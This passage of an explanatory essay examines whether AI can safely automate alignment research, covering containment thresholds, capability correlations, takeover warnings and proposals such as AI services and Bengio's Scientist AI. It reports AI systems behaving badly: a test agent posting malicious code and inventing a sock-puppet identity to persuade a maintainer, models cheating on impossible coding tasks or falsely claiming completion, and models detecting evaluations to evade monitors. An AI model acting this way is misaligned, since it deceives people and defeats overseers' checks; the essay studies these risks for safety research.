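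It is also unclear whether people resist manipulation as well as the first commenter supposed. Others pointed out how often people fall for fairly obvious tricks, and the commenter replied that things would be far worse if people hadn't evolved to resist manipulation. An AI with many people to talk to can also look for one who is already sympathetic. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano warned that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another. This may not take superhuman persuasion. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts Christiano's description of a recent test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. It then used a trick common among ordinary fraudsters, creating a second identity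 that posed as a user of the product to help convince the human maintainer that the request was reasonable.

Someone replied to the suspicious commenter that an AI might be superhuman at one task, such as nanotechnology, and no better than humans at hacking or deception. The commenter agreed, but thought developers would have to watch the AI's internal states and guide what it learned, because treating it as a black box and relying on containment would be nowhere near safe enough. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about whether such an AI would appear without special effort.

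### How closely abilities rise together

Scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, give some idea of how closely AI abilities go together. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. So a model that does well in one category usually does well in others too.

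Abilities correlate partly because newer models are better at everything, and Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to correct for this. Across eight benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.82. For five benchmarks and 19 models with complete scores, Krakauer subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict. The average correlation was still 0.71, so abilities go together even among models of similar age.

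More recent models may be less uniform. Krakauer found that a single general factor could account for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length. In people the figure is typically 40–60%. The fall is suggestive at best, because there were only four models in the newer group and they scored close to the maximum on some of the tests, which tends to lower correlations.

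After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that most pairs of abilities were negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. This is not evidence of a trade-off between useful and dangerous skills. If five tests contribute about equally to a general factor, removing that factor forces the average correlation of what remains to about −0.25, whatever the abilities are like.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a wider range of tests and finds a weaker general factor, which accounts for about half of the variation. A second, much smaller factor separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were unusually good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This factor was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents, which suggests that a company can change what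 a model is good at by choosing what to work on.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why abilities rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and a developer can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would be similar in either world. The difference matters for containment because only in a contingent world could a developer leave out a dangerous skill by not training it. Epoch AI takes the heavy spending on specialised training data as some evidence for the contingent world, but doesn't consider the matter settled.

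None of these analyses measures the correlation between skill at alignment research and the ability to escape. The scores also come from models that companies chose to build, and nobody was trying to build one that was excellent at research but very bad at hacking.

### An illustration with made-up thresholds

A simple calculation illustrates what such correlations would imply, though nobody knows where either threshold lies. Suppose that research skill and dangerous skill, both measured in standard deviations from the average, have a joint normal distribution across AI models, and that the alignment work takes a research skill of 3. If the correlation between the skills is ρ, the dangerous skill of a model exactly at that level has an expected value of 3ρ and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

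Suppose the danger threshold is also 3. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected dangerous skill is 1.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.87, and the model has about a 4% chance of crossing the threshold. At 0.9, the expected skill is 2.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.44, so the chance rises to 25%. The table gives the chances for other thresholds and for a correlation of 0.7, which is close to the measured values.

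| Danger threshold | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 56% | 95% |
| 3 | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A high correlation between the dangerous skill and the research skill increases the risk if the danger threshold is at or below the usefulness threshold. If escape takes much more skill than the research does, a high correlation is harmless, and can even help by keeping the dangerous skill close to the research skill. In this example, moving the danger threshold by one standard deviation usually matters more than any plausible change in the correlation. Better containment could raise the danger threshold, but there may also be several ways to escape. If hacking, persuasion and sabotage would each be enough, and each skill had a 4% chance of being above its threshold, the total risk could be as high as about 12%.

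The calculation also treats the model as a random draw, whereas developers can test a model and discard it if it looks dangerous. If each model had a 25% chance of crossing the threshold, they would probably find a safe one quickly, but at 95% they would have to reject about nineteen models out of twenty and would need a test good enough to recognise the twentieth. If models trained in the same way all turned out alike, they might never find a safe one.

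### Christiano's warning in 2026

On 9 November 2026 Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Field reports. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), by takeover he meant that AIs pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

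This doesn't contradict what he wrote in 2022, though it sounds like a change of mind. He claimed then that AIs would be useful before they were catastrophically dangerous, but he never said that the useful period would be long or that people would use it well. The first point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is that powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the world Christiano now describes remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016, except for the timing.

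The timing of this help makes the 2022 claim less reassuring. By Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AIs will find a solution during an "intelligence explosion", when AIs rapidly improve AI. Yet Christiano thinks people would quite likely lose control at some point in a rapid explosion, so much of the help might come from AIs that are already close to the danger threshold or past it. Patel also reports Christiano's view that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of controlling it, which is more pessimistic than Ngo's view in 2021.

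Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Without that protection, he argues, a company might see its models going wrong and want to stop, but another country could steal the technology and continue.

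## What alignment research requires of the AI that does it

Alignment research ranges from fixing a training script to deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. An AI could be good at some of these tasks and very bad at others. Some of the tasks also require much more dangerous skills than the rest.

### Seven kinds of work

Most of the examples in the table come from Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research*. The last column lists dangerous skills that the work would exercise, though an AI might do the work well without being good enough at those skills to escape.

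| Kind of work | Example | Ability it needs | Dangerous ability it overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running experiments | Training a model on insecure code and finding that it becomes misaligned in other ways | Programming, managing computers, statistics | Hacking, planting flaws in software |
| Searching for training methods | Training a model to look only a short way ahead, so that it cheats less | Predicting how training changes behaviour | Shaping the goals of later models |
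| Designing tests | Checking which auditing methods can find a model's hidden objective | Modelling deception, guessing what a model will notice | Recognising tests and passing them |
| Reading a model's internals | Tracing how a model worked backwards to a false answer, whatever its written reasoning suggests | Mathematics, finding patterns in large networks | Knowledge of systems like itself, including how to fool probes |
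| Attacking a model to find failures | Using one AI to provoke another into misbehaving | Finding weaknesses, inventing believable situations | Manipulation, getting past safeguards |
| Theory of agents and goals | Defining mathematically what makes something an agent | Inventing concepts, proving theorems | Reasoning about its own goals and how to protect them |
| Judging whether a model is safe | Deciding what ten related papers together show about the next model | Weighing uncertain evidence | Knowing the gaps in the safeguards and what would persuade people to overlook them |

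Anthropic already uses AI to attack its models. Leike, who now works on alignment there, describes the process in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people. The agent tries to make the target model misbehave, and a separate model judges the transcript. This is only partly practice at manipulating people, because tricks that work on a language model may not work on a person. But those tricks might well work on a language model that is monitoring the agent.

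Knowing how to make a model dangerous is also less useful without access to its training data. According to Leike, Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect it was being tested. Researchers removed the data, and the finished model was less suspicious and better behaved. Someone with the same knowledge could instead make a model behave worse, and Leike thinks it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. An AI would have to change the training data to do this, so a company could let it propose changes and have people make them.

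The alignment research that needs the least access tends to be the hardest to check. An AI could study the theory of agents as an oracle, which only answers questions, on an isolated computer, but people may have no way to tell whether the resulting theory is right. Experiments are easier to check because people can repeat them, but the AI would need models to train and permission to run code. Tighter containment therefore pushes an AI towards the research that people are worst at judging.

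Carlsmith quotes a longer version of Yudkowsky's list of dangerous subjects, which adds game theory and computer security to AI design and human psychology. Yudkowsky contrasts an AI that must understand these subjects with one that only has to understand biology, which people could use to look for ways to make adults more intelligent, though he thinks even that would probably be lethal. Carlsmith agrees that alignment involves more dangerous subjects than narrower sciences do, but replies that AIs trained on internet text have already encountered all of them, and that he considers the extra risk worth taking. His point about internet text addresses knowledge better than skill, because a model that has read about deception isn't necessarily good at designing tests for it, and training it to design them might make it better at deceiving.

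Soares worries instead about what the AI would be inclined to do. He broadly endorses the view that some research requires a person to keep asking what they are really trying to do, and that an AI asking itself this might change its aims. Carlsmith answers that each AI could work on a limited task with a short-term target, and that an AI studying a network's internals may not need to know much about its own situation. An AI designing tests is more likely to need that knowledge, since it has to guess what another model could work out about its situation.

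### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge the results. Sometimes they only check whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. He includes mathematics here because people have reliable ways of checking it. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people can only think and argue about an idea.

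This division depends on whether people can check the work, not on how much insight it takes. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. In the table, the first five kinds of work are mainly empirical, while judging safety is mainly conceptual. The theory of agents is mixed, since people can check a proof about agents but not whether its definition of an agent is good.

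Carlsmith would automate empirical research first because people can judge it better than conceptual research. They have a good record of judging work in sciences like biology and physics, and alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists. They can inspect and change any part of a neural network, and they can run experiments at the speed of a computer. People have a much worse record of judging conceptual research, where disagreements can last indefinitely. Yudkowsky complained that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano about alignment, even though both were honest and human.

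Automated empirical researchers could look for better ways to judge conceptual work. In one experiment Carlsmith suggests, developers would keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce those results with its help. In another, researchers would put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance helped readers notice them. They could also train an AI on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade, as evidence of how it would do on problems people can't grade. Carlsmith denies that this approach is circular, because people can build an AI that does physics without first doing a lot of physics themselves.

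If this works, the first useful AI only needs to be a good experimenter, which lowers the usefulness threshold. But Carlsmith acknowledges that these experiments work best where experts agree on the answers. Empirical research also requires some judgements that people can't easily check. For example, a test meant to measure honesty might instead measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can usually confirm such a flaw if an AI points it out, but if the AI reports no flaws, they can't easily check that there are none. Carlsmith also thinks the case for trusting an alignment MVP is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine all the evidence into an estimate of the risk.

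### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In May 2026, four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued that this last step could go disastrously wrong. Their paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, uses Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

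Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People easily recognise a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes something look like one. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea safely. People who wrongly believe that an AI is safe may not discover their mistake until they have deployed it.

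The decision to deploy a model depends on at least two tasks of this kind. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models trained to misbehave, and probes of the AI's internal states. The first task is to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the AI itself. The second is to combine the results into what the paper calls an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming.

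Even tasks that look well defined require judgements like these. An agent attacking a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in, and how to interpret what it does. A poor choice can affect the assessment even if the code works.

### Errors without scheming

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI is not scheming and argue that it could still mislead people. If people reward research that looks right, the AI learns to produce research that looks right, and reviewers are likely to miss any remaining errors. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later, reviewers may have too many papers to read, or face arguments that no human can follow.

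There are already signs that training has this effect. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AIs improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. People noticed these failures, so the failures are better evidence that AIs make misleading errors than that reviewers will miss them.

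An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. As an invented example, suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before the papers are considered, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3¹⁰ to 1, a chance of about 1 in 59,000 that the model is scheming. But suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 10% × 50%, or 5%, roughly 3,000 times higher.

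Human researchers share assumptions too, but according to the paper, AIs' errors are likely to be more alike, since copies of one model aren't independent. Some shared assumptions could also suddenly become false. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

More human feedback won't solve the problem, because the feedback is a source of error. Training an AI on something easier, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, may not teach it to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI could predict their results perfectly without learning anything about honesty. Developers could instead break a difficult judgement into smaller questions, or have two AIs debate it in front of a person. This may help if people can answer the smaller questions more reliably. But according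 to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods of this kind have no good way to combine estimates that depend on one another.

A convincing but wrong assessment is therefore a serious possibility, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely one is. It proposes an experiment that would help, in which one team uses an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses its own AI to try to find them.

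### Safe to contain but not useful enough

A wrong assessment can be disastrous even if the AI that wrote it can't escape containment and doesn't want to, because people may believe it and deploy a more capable model that is misaligned. Such an AI is outside D because it can't defeat its containment. It is also outside U because its work isn't good enough, though its developers may have been sure that it was in U.

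Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suspects that AIs making "innocent" mistakes in alignment research could be a worse problem than AIs not trying hard to solve alignment. People can notice a lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks, which gives developers a chance to fix it. Developers might then have AIs that seem aligned and do try, but that make innocent mistakes on the hardest problems. Their solutions would look good both to people and to the AIs themselves.

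For the plan to work, therefore, either the AI must be good at judgement as well as experiments, or people must be able to supply the judgement themselves. This raises the level of capability the AI needs to be useful, but it doesn't show that this level is above the one at which the AI becomes dangerous. An AI could be excellent at weighing evidence yet unable to hack anything. Its knowledge of which evidence persuades people would be more worrying, although reviewers could limit the risk by restricting how it presents its case.

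### How much the measurable work can achieve

Leike accepts that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though much of its supervision research that year was aimed at them. He thinks automated alignment research can go ahead without that progress, because researchers have found ways to score many parts of the work. One score, "performance gap recovered", applies to experiments where a weak model supervises a stronger one. It is 0 if the stronger model ends up no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. AI agents have already worked on raising this score. Anthropic also scores its production models with the auditing agent, which Leike calls very imperfect but the best measure available.

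Where there is no score, Leike suggests writing a detailed marking guide and revising it until AIs find it hard to game. AIs could also make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas, keeping the interesting results and replicating them several times. He adds that decisions requiring taste take up a very small fraction of researchers' time. If that fraction were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, research could go twenty times faster. But researchers would be making those decisions twenty times as often, and decisions that take little time can still be among the most important.

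Leike also thinks people can start with a minimal viable product for alignment, an AI about as good at alignment research as they are, instead of aligning superintelligence directly. They can understand its work because it is in their own field. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a memo by an Anthropic researcher, similarly argues that supervision becomes hard when an AI's actions are too complex for people to check. Its author thought that current models had not really reached that point.

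Bowkis and colleagues would agree that supervision is easier now, but they don't think success now shows that the same methods will work later. AIs well below genius level could do the measurable work of finding better training methods and catching many failures, but that work can't by itself show that a model that scores well is safe.

### Whether capabilities research is easier to automate

Research that makes AI more capable also involves fuzzy judgements, but people can usually find out safely whether they were right. Charlie Griffin, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this comparison in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Doctors can learn a lot about a drug by giving it to patients, but the drug may kill the patients. An experiment in a dish is safe but may not show what happens in a body. Someone training an AI to make money, however,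 can start with a virtual trading account, then use real money, and eventually let the AI run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback, and a failure usually only loses money. Developers can't release a superintelligence to find out whether it is misaligned, because after a catastrophe it would be too late to correct the training.

Dai worries that this makes capabilities research inherently easier to automate, so that no amount of effort on automating alignment could remove the disadvantage. If Dai is right, AI could help us reach the danger threshold sooner before it helps much with alignment.

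Alignment research has some advantages. Carlsmith notes that its experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. Companies also have commercial reasons to make AIs better at fuzzy work, such as designing products or planning a business. However, the saving in computing power could disappear if ordinary training produced scheming models, because researchers might then have to train many models from scratch to learn how to prevent scheming.

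## Whether alignment resembles the problems narrow AI has solved

Ngo opened his September 2021 write-up by observing that AI has repeatedly mastered tasks while being far less general than people expected it would need to be. People once considered chess the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the program that mastered it was useless for almost everything else. Go took more flexible learning, but the programs that beat people at it could not do other work. Narrow systems went on to master the video games StarCraft and Dota and to predict the shapes of proteins. If alignment research is another problem of this kind, a narrow system might do it without having the skills to escape.

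### AlphaZero

In 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone. It combines a neural network with a search. The network looks at a position and gives a probability to each legal move, along with a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search then explores possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

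Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. At first the formula favours moves with a high P that the search has hardly tried. As n grows, Q matters more. During training AlphaZero ran 800 of these explorations before each move, and it tended to play the move it had tried most often.

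The network starts with random settings, and AlphaZero plays both sides of each game. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its values move closer to the game's actual result. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would, and it improves as the network does, so the network can keep learning from a slightly better player.

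AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its learned judgement made up for a much smaller search.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape by experiment can take years. DeepMind had no fast, accurate simulator of folding, so it trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had published. Given a new chain, the system first searches databases for similar chains from other species and lines them up. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one is often harmful unless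 the other compensates.

The network keeps one table of the related chains and another of the relationships between every pair of positions. It revises both repeatedly, using each to improve the other. A final module places every amino acid in space. The network feeds this prediction back in a few times to refine it, and estimates how accurate each part is.

CASP, a contest held every two years, provided a blind test of protein structure prediction. For CASP14, in 2020, the organisers gave out protein chains whose structures experimenters had worked out but not yet published, so no team could have trained on the answers. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest proteins.

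In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. He uses the story to argue that people underestimate superintelligence, but it also supports Ngo, because AlphaFold 2, the system that did it, was useless for almost anything else. However, biologists had picked out a part of the problem that they could score, and AlphaFold 2 predicts only a protein's final shape. How the chain reaches that shape is a separate problem, and some proteins have no fixed shape.

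### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches for better computer programs. A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), language models then propose changes to programs from its database, and the evaluator scores the new programs. AlphaEvolve returns only the best correct ones to the database, while keeping some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. In some of the experiments in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evolving program was itself a search method. The evaluator gave it a fixed time to look for a mathematical object and scored the best one it found.

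AlphaEvolve found a way to save 0.7% of Google's total computing resources and helped improve the company's next AI chip, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, also describes uses in power grids and the natural sciences. Hong's *Google DeepMind releases one year results for AlphaEvolve* reports that it cut errors in detecting DNA variants by 30%. Google made the system generally available in July 2026.

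People still had to do some difficult thinking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An evaluator with a loophole rewards programs that exploit it.

AlphaEvolve is also not narrow in the way AlphaZero is. Its job is narrow, but its language models belong to Gemini, Google's family of general models. General models have started to do work that once seemed to need specialised ones. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 attached to their targets in the laboratory. Ngo's pattern shows that a narrow system can be enough for some hard problems, but companies may still use a general one if they already have it.

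### What made these problems suitable

All three systems had a fixed objective and a score that was easy to compute and that their developers could trust. They also had plenty of data or a way to generate it, and their failures during development were harmless, such as a lost practice game or a program with a low score. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that AlphaEvolve and similar systems work only in fields that have evaluators.

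Whether a system fails harmlessly depends partly on what it can output. *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that if a system has few possible outputs, people can list them all in advance and check that none is dangerous. Nobody can do this for an AI that writes research papers or code.

These conditions also explain some of the pattern Ngo noticed. Researchers chose to work on problems with clear scores, so narrow systems solved those. Ordinary conversation and writing code from a vague request had no such scores, and general language models were the first systems to do them well. Ngo's examples show that people are bad at guessing how much generality a problem needs, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular unsolved problem needs little generality.

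The table compares the solved problems with three from alignment.

| Problem | Fixed objective | Trustworthy score | Data or simulator | Harmless failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go (AlphaZero) | Win | Rules decide | Unlimited self-play | Yes |
| Protein structure (AlphaFold 2) | Match the real shape | Comparison with experiments | About 170,000 structures | Yes, in development |
| Better programs (AlphaEvolve) | Set by the user | Evaluator, if well written | Running the program | Yes, in testing |
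| Reducing sycophancy | For factual questions | Partly | Plenty of conversations | Mostly |
| Explaining a network's internals | Disputed | Partly | The network itself | Mostly |
| Establishing that a model is not scheming | Clear in principle | No | Only substitutes | Not if people rely on a wrong answer |

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training on human ratings makes this behaviour worse, because it rewards a model for pleasing the rater. Developers used approval as an easily collected measure of helpfulness, and models learned to win approval through flattery.

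Researchers can build a better score for factual questions. Suppose a test has 100 conversations in which the model is right and the user objects, and 100 in which the model is wrong and the user corrects it. A model that always gives in responds properly 100 times, and so does a model that never gives in. To do better, a model has to distinguish correct objections from incorrect ones.

A narrow search could try many mixtures of training data and keep those that produce the models with the best scores on new questions. It would need no skill at hacking and wouldn't have to understand flattery. Each attempt would take far more computation than a practice game of chess, since it involves training a model, but the search would otherwise be close to what AlphaEvolve does. But the score doesn't cover everything people mean by sycophancy. If a user asks for an opinion on a poem or a business plan,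 there may be no correct answer to compare with the model's.

### Explaining a network

Researchers who study a model's internals can work on the network itself, which is better than a simulator. They can run it as often as they like and change any part of it, but they have no agreed definition of a good explanation.

Researchers can score an explanation of a neuron by how well it predicts when the neuron will be active. But if a neuron usually responds to French text and also triggers sabotage on one input in a million, an explanation that mentions only French could be right 99.9999% of the time and still omit the sabotage, which matters most. Researchers can also build small networks that run a known algorithm, then check whether a method finds it. The known algorithms serve as correct answers, much as known protein structures did in training AlphaFold 2. However, nobody has a full set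 of answers for even one large model, and a method that works on small networks may fail on large ones.

A network might also detect the experiment. At LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, researchers disturbed models' internal activity during one sentence, either by switching off parts of it or by adding random noise. They then asked the models to identify the sentence. All the models could easily detect and locate the change, often with perfect accuracy. This removes one reason for assuming that models couldn't behave differently to mislead researchers, though it doesn't show that they would.

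### Scheming

Whether a model is scheming seems to be a factual question, like the shape of a protein. Testing a prediction about a protein doesn't change how it folds, but Bengio and Richardson's paper cites evidence that language models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour.

This undermines the usual way of learning from tests. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of situations, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the chance that 3,000 tests all miss it is about 5%, so 3,000 clean results would be good evidence that p is lower than that. But this works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real situations. If it recognises every test and behaves well until the test is over, running more tests would not improve the evidence.

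Narrow AI can learn to beat an opponent when it can tell who won. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against an opponent, and the rules always determined the result. When an investigator searches a model for signs of scheming and finds none, there may be no way to tell whether the model is honest or the investigator missed its scheming. Researchers can score a detector on models they have trained to scheme, but these are only substitutes for a model that learned to scheme by itself.

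A narrow system could therefore help with all three problems, but its score would be least informative when people were deciding whether to trust a powerful model. Drexler and Bengio have proposed ways to automate more of the research without a general agent.

### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI should be pictured as a large collection of services rather than a single mind with goals. Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that produces a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in a bounded time. In Drexler's account, the services together could do anything a general AI could, including develop new services. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

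*The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, the slides for a talk Drexler gave that January, describes research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". For alignment, one service could propose a change to a training method, another could test it, and a third could look for mistakes in the results. People would choose the goals and decide what to do next. No service would need a long-term plan or access to the whole project. Drexler thinks that competing services could check one another and that collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

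A bounded task can require broad knowledge. Sotala's example is superintelligent translation, which would take a detailed understanding of engineering, history and science. Drexler argues that a system can know all this and still be safe if it is strongly focused on its task. He thinks AI services would mitigate the problem of controlling general agents but not solve it, and could help somebody build a dangerous one.

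Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. Companies sell AI as products for particular jobs, but the same general model often does many of those jobs, with different instructions and permissions each time. A model that only checks code for one service may still have the skills to break into the computer it runs on. The service limits what the model can access but not its abilities, so it is a form of containment rather than a narrow system.

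### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals. It would explain the world and predict what will happen without trying to change anything. One of its three intended uses is research on how to build superintelligence more safely, which they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

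The AI learns from modified text. If someone wrote that a drug works, the training data record that the person said so, and whether the drug works is a separate question with an unknown answer. The AI learns to estimate the probability of each possible answer from all the evidence. In principle, this lets it learn from liars and flatterers without imitating them. Training also never rewards the AI for the effects of its predictions, so it gains nothing by making predictions that influence what people do. LawZero calls this property "consequence invariance".

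When the AI has to do more than answer questions, separate code that people can inspect determines how its predictions are used. A guardrail uses the AI's estimate of how much each output would raise the chance of a specified harm, and blocks the output if the rise is too big. It measures the rise in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Going from a 1% to a 2% risk raises the log-odds by about 0.70, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would block that output.

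To do alignment research, the Scientist AI could suggest several explanations for why a training method makes models deceptive and estimate the probability of each. It could then predict the results of possible experiments under each explanation. People could run the experiment that would best distinguish between the explanations and add the result to the data for the next version. If asked whether a particular model is scheming, the Scientist AI might say only that there is a 20% chance, given the evidence. That estimate would be much better than a convincing argument that the model is safe, though it wouldn't solve the problem.

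### LawZero's safety argument

In the paper LawZero published in July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and their colleagues argue mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They compare predictors that do about equally well on the training objective. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest fraction of these predictors that is dangerous before training, at any level of performance, and C is the most that training can multiply this fraction by. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

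Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors often share a cause. A predictor that wrongly classed flattery as harmless might misjudge all of those messages. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the researchers accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the training objective hardly penalised the relevant errors. They expect C to be small because training has no direct reason to favour dangerous predictors. In practice, nobody can calculate C or R directly.

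The argument also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build from the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test its assumptions. The method for rewriting the training data exists only as a list of requirements. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test the main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AIs, so it is too early to know whether a Scientist AI would be good enough at research to be useful.

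### The ability needed to model agents

The main objection to both proposals is that predicting agents well already takes general ability. To predict how a deceptive model would get past its monitors, an AI has to work out a good way of getting past them. Commenting on Ngo's idea of an AI that only answers questions, Yudkowsky asked which limited set of questions an AI could answer to save the world without needing dangerously general machinery.

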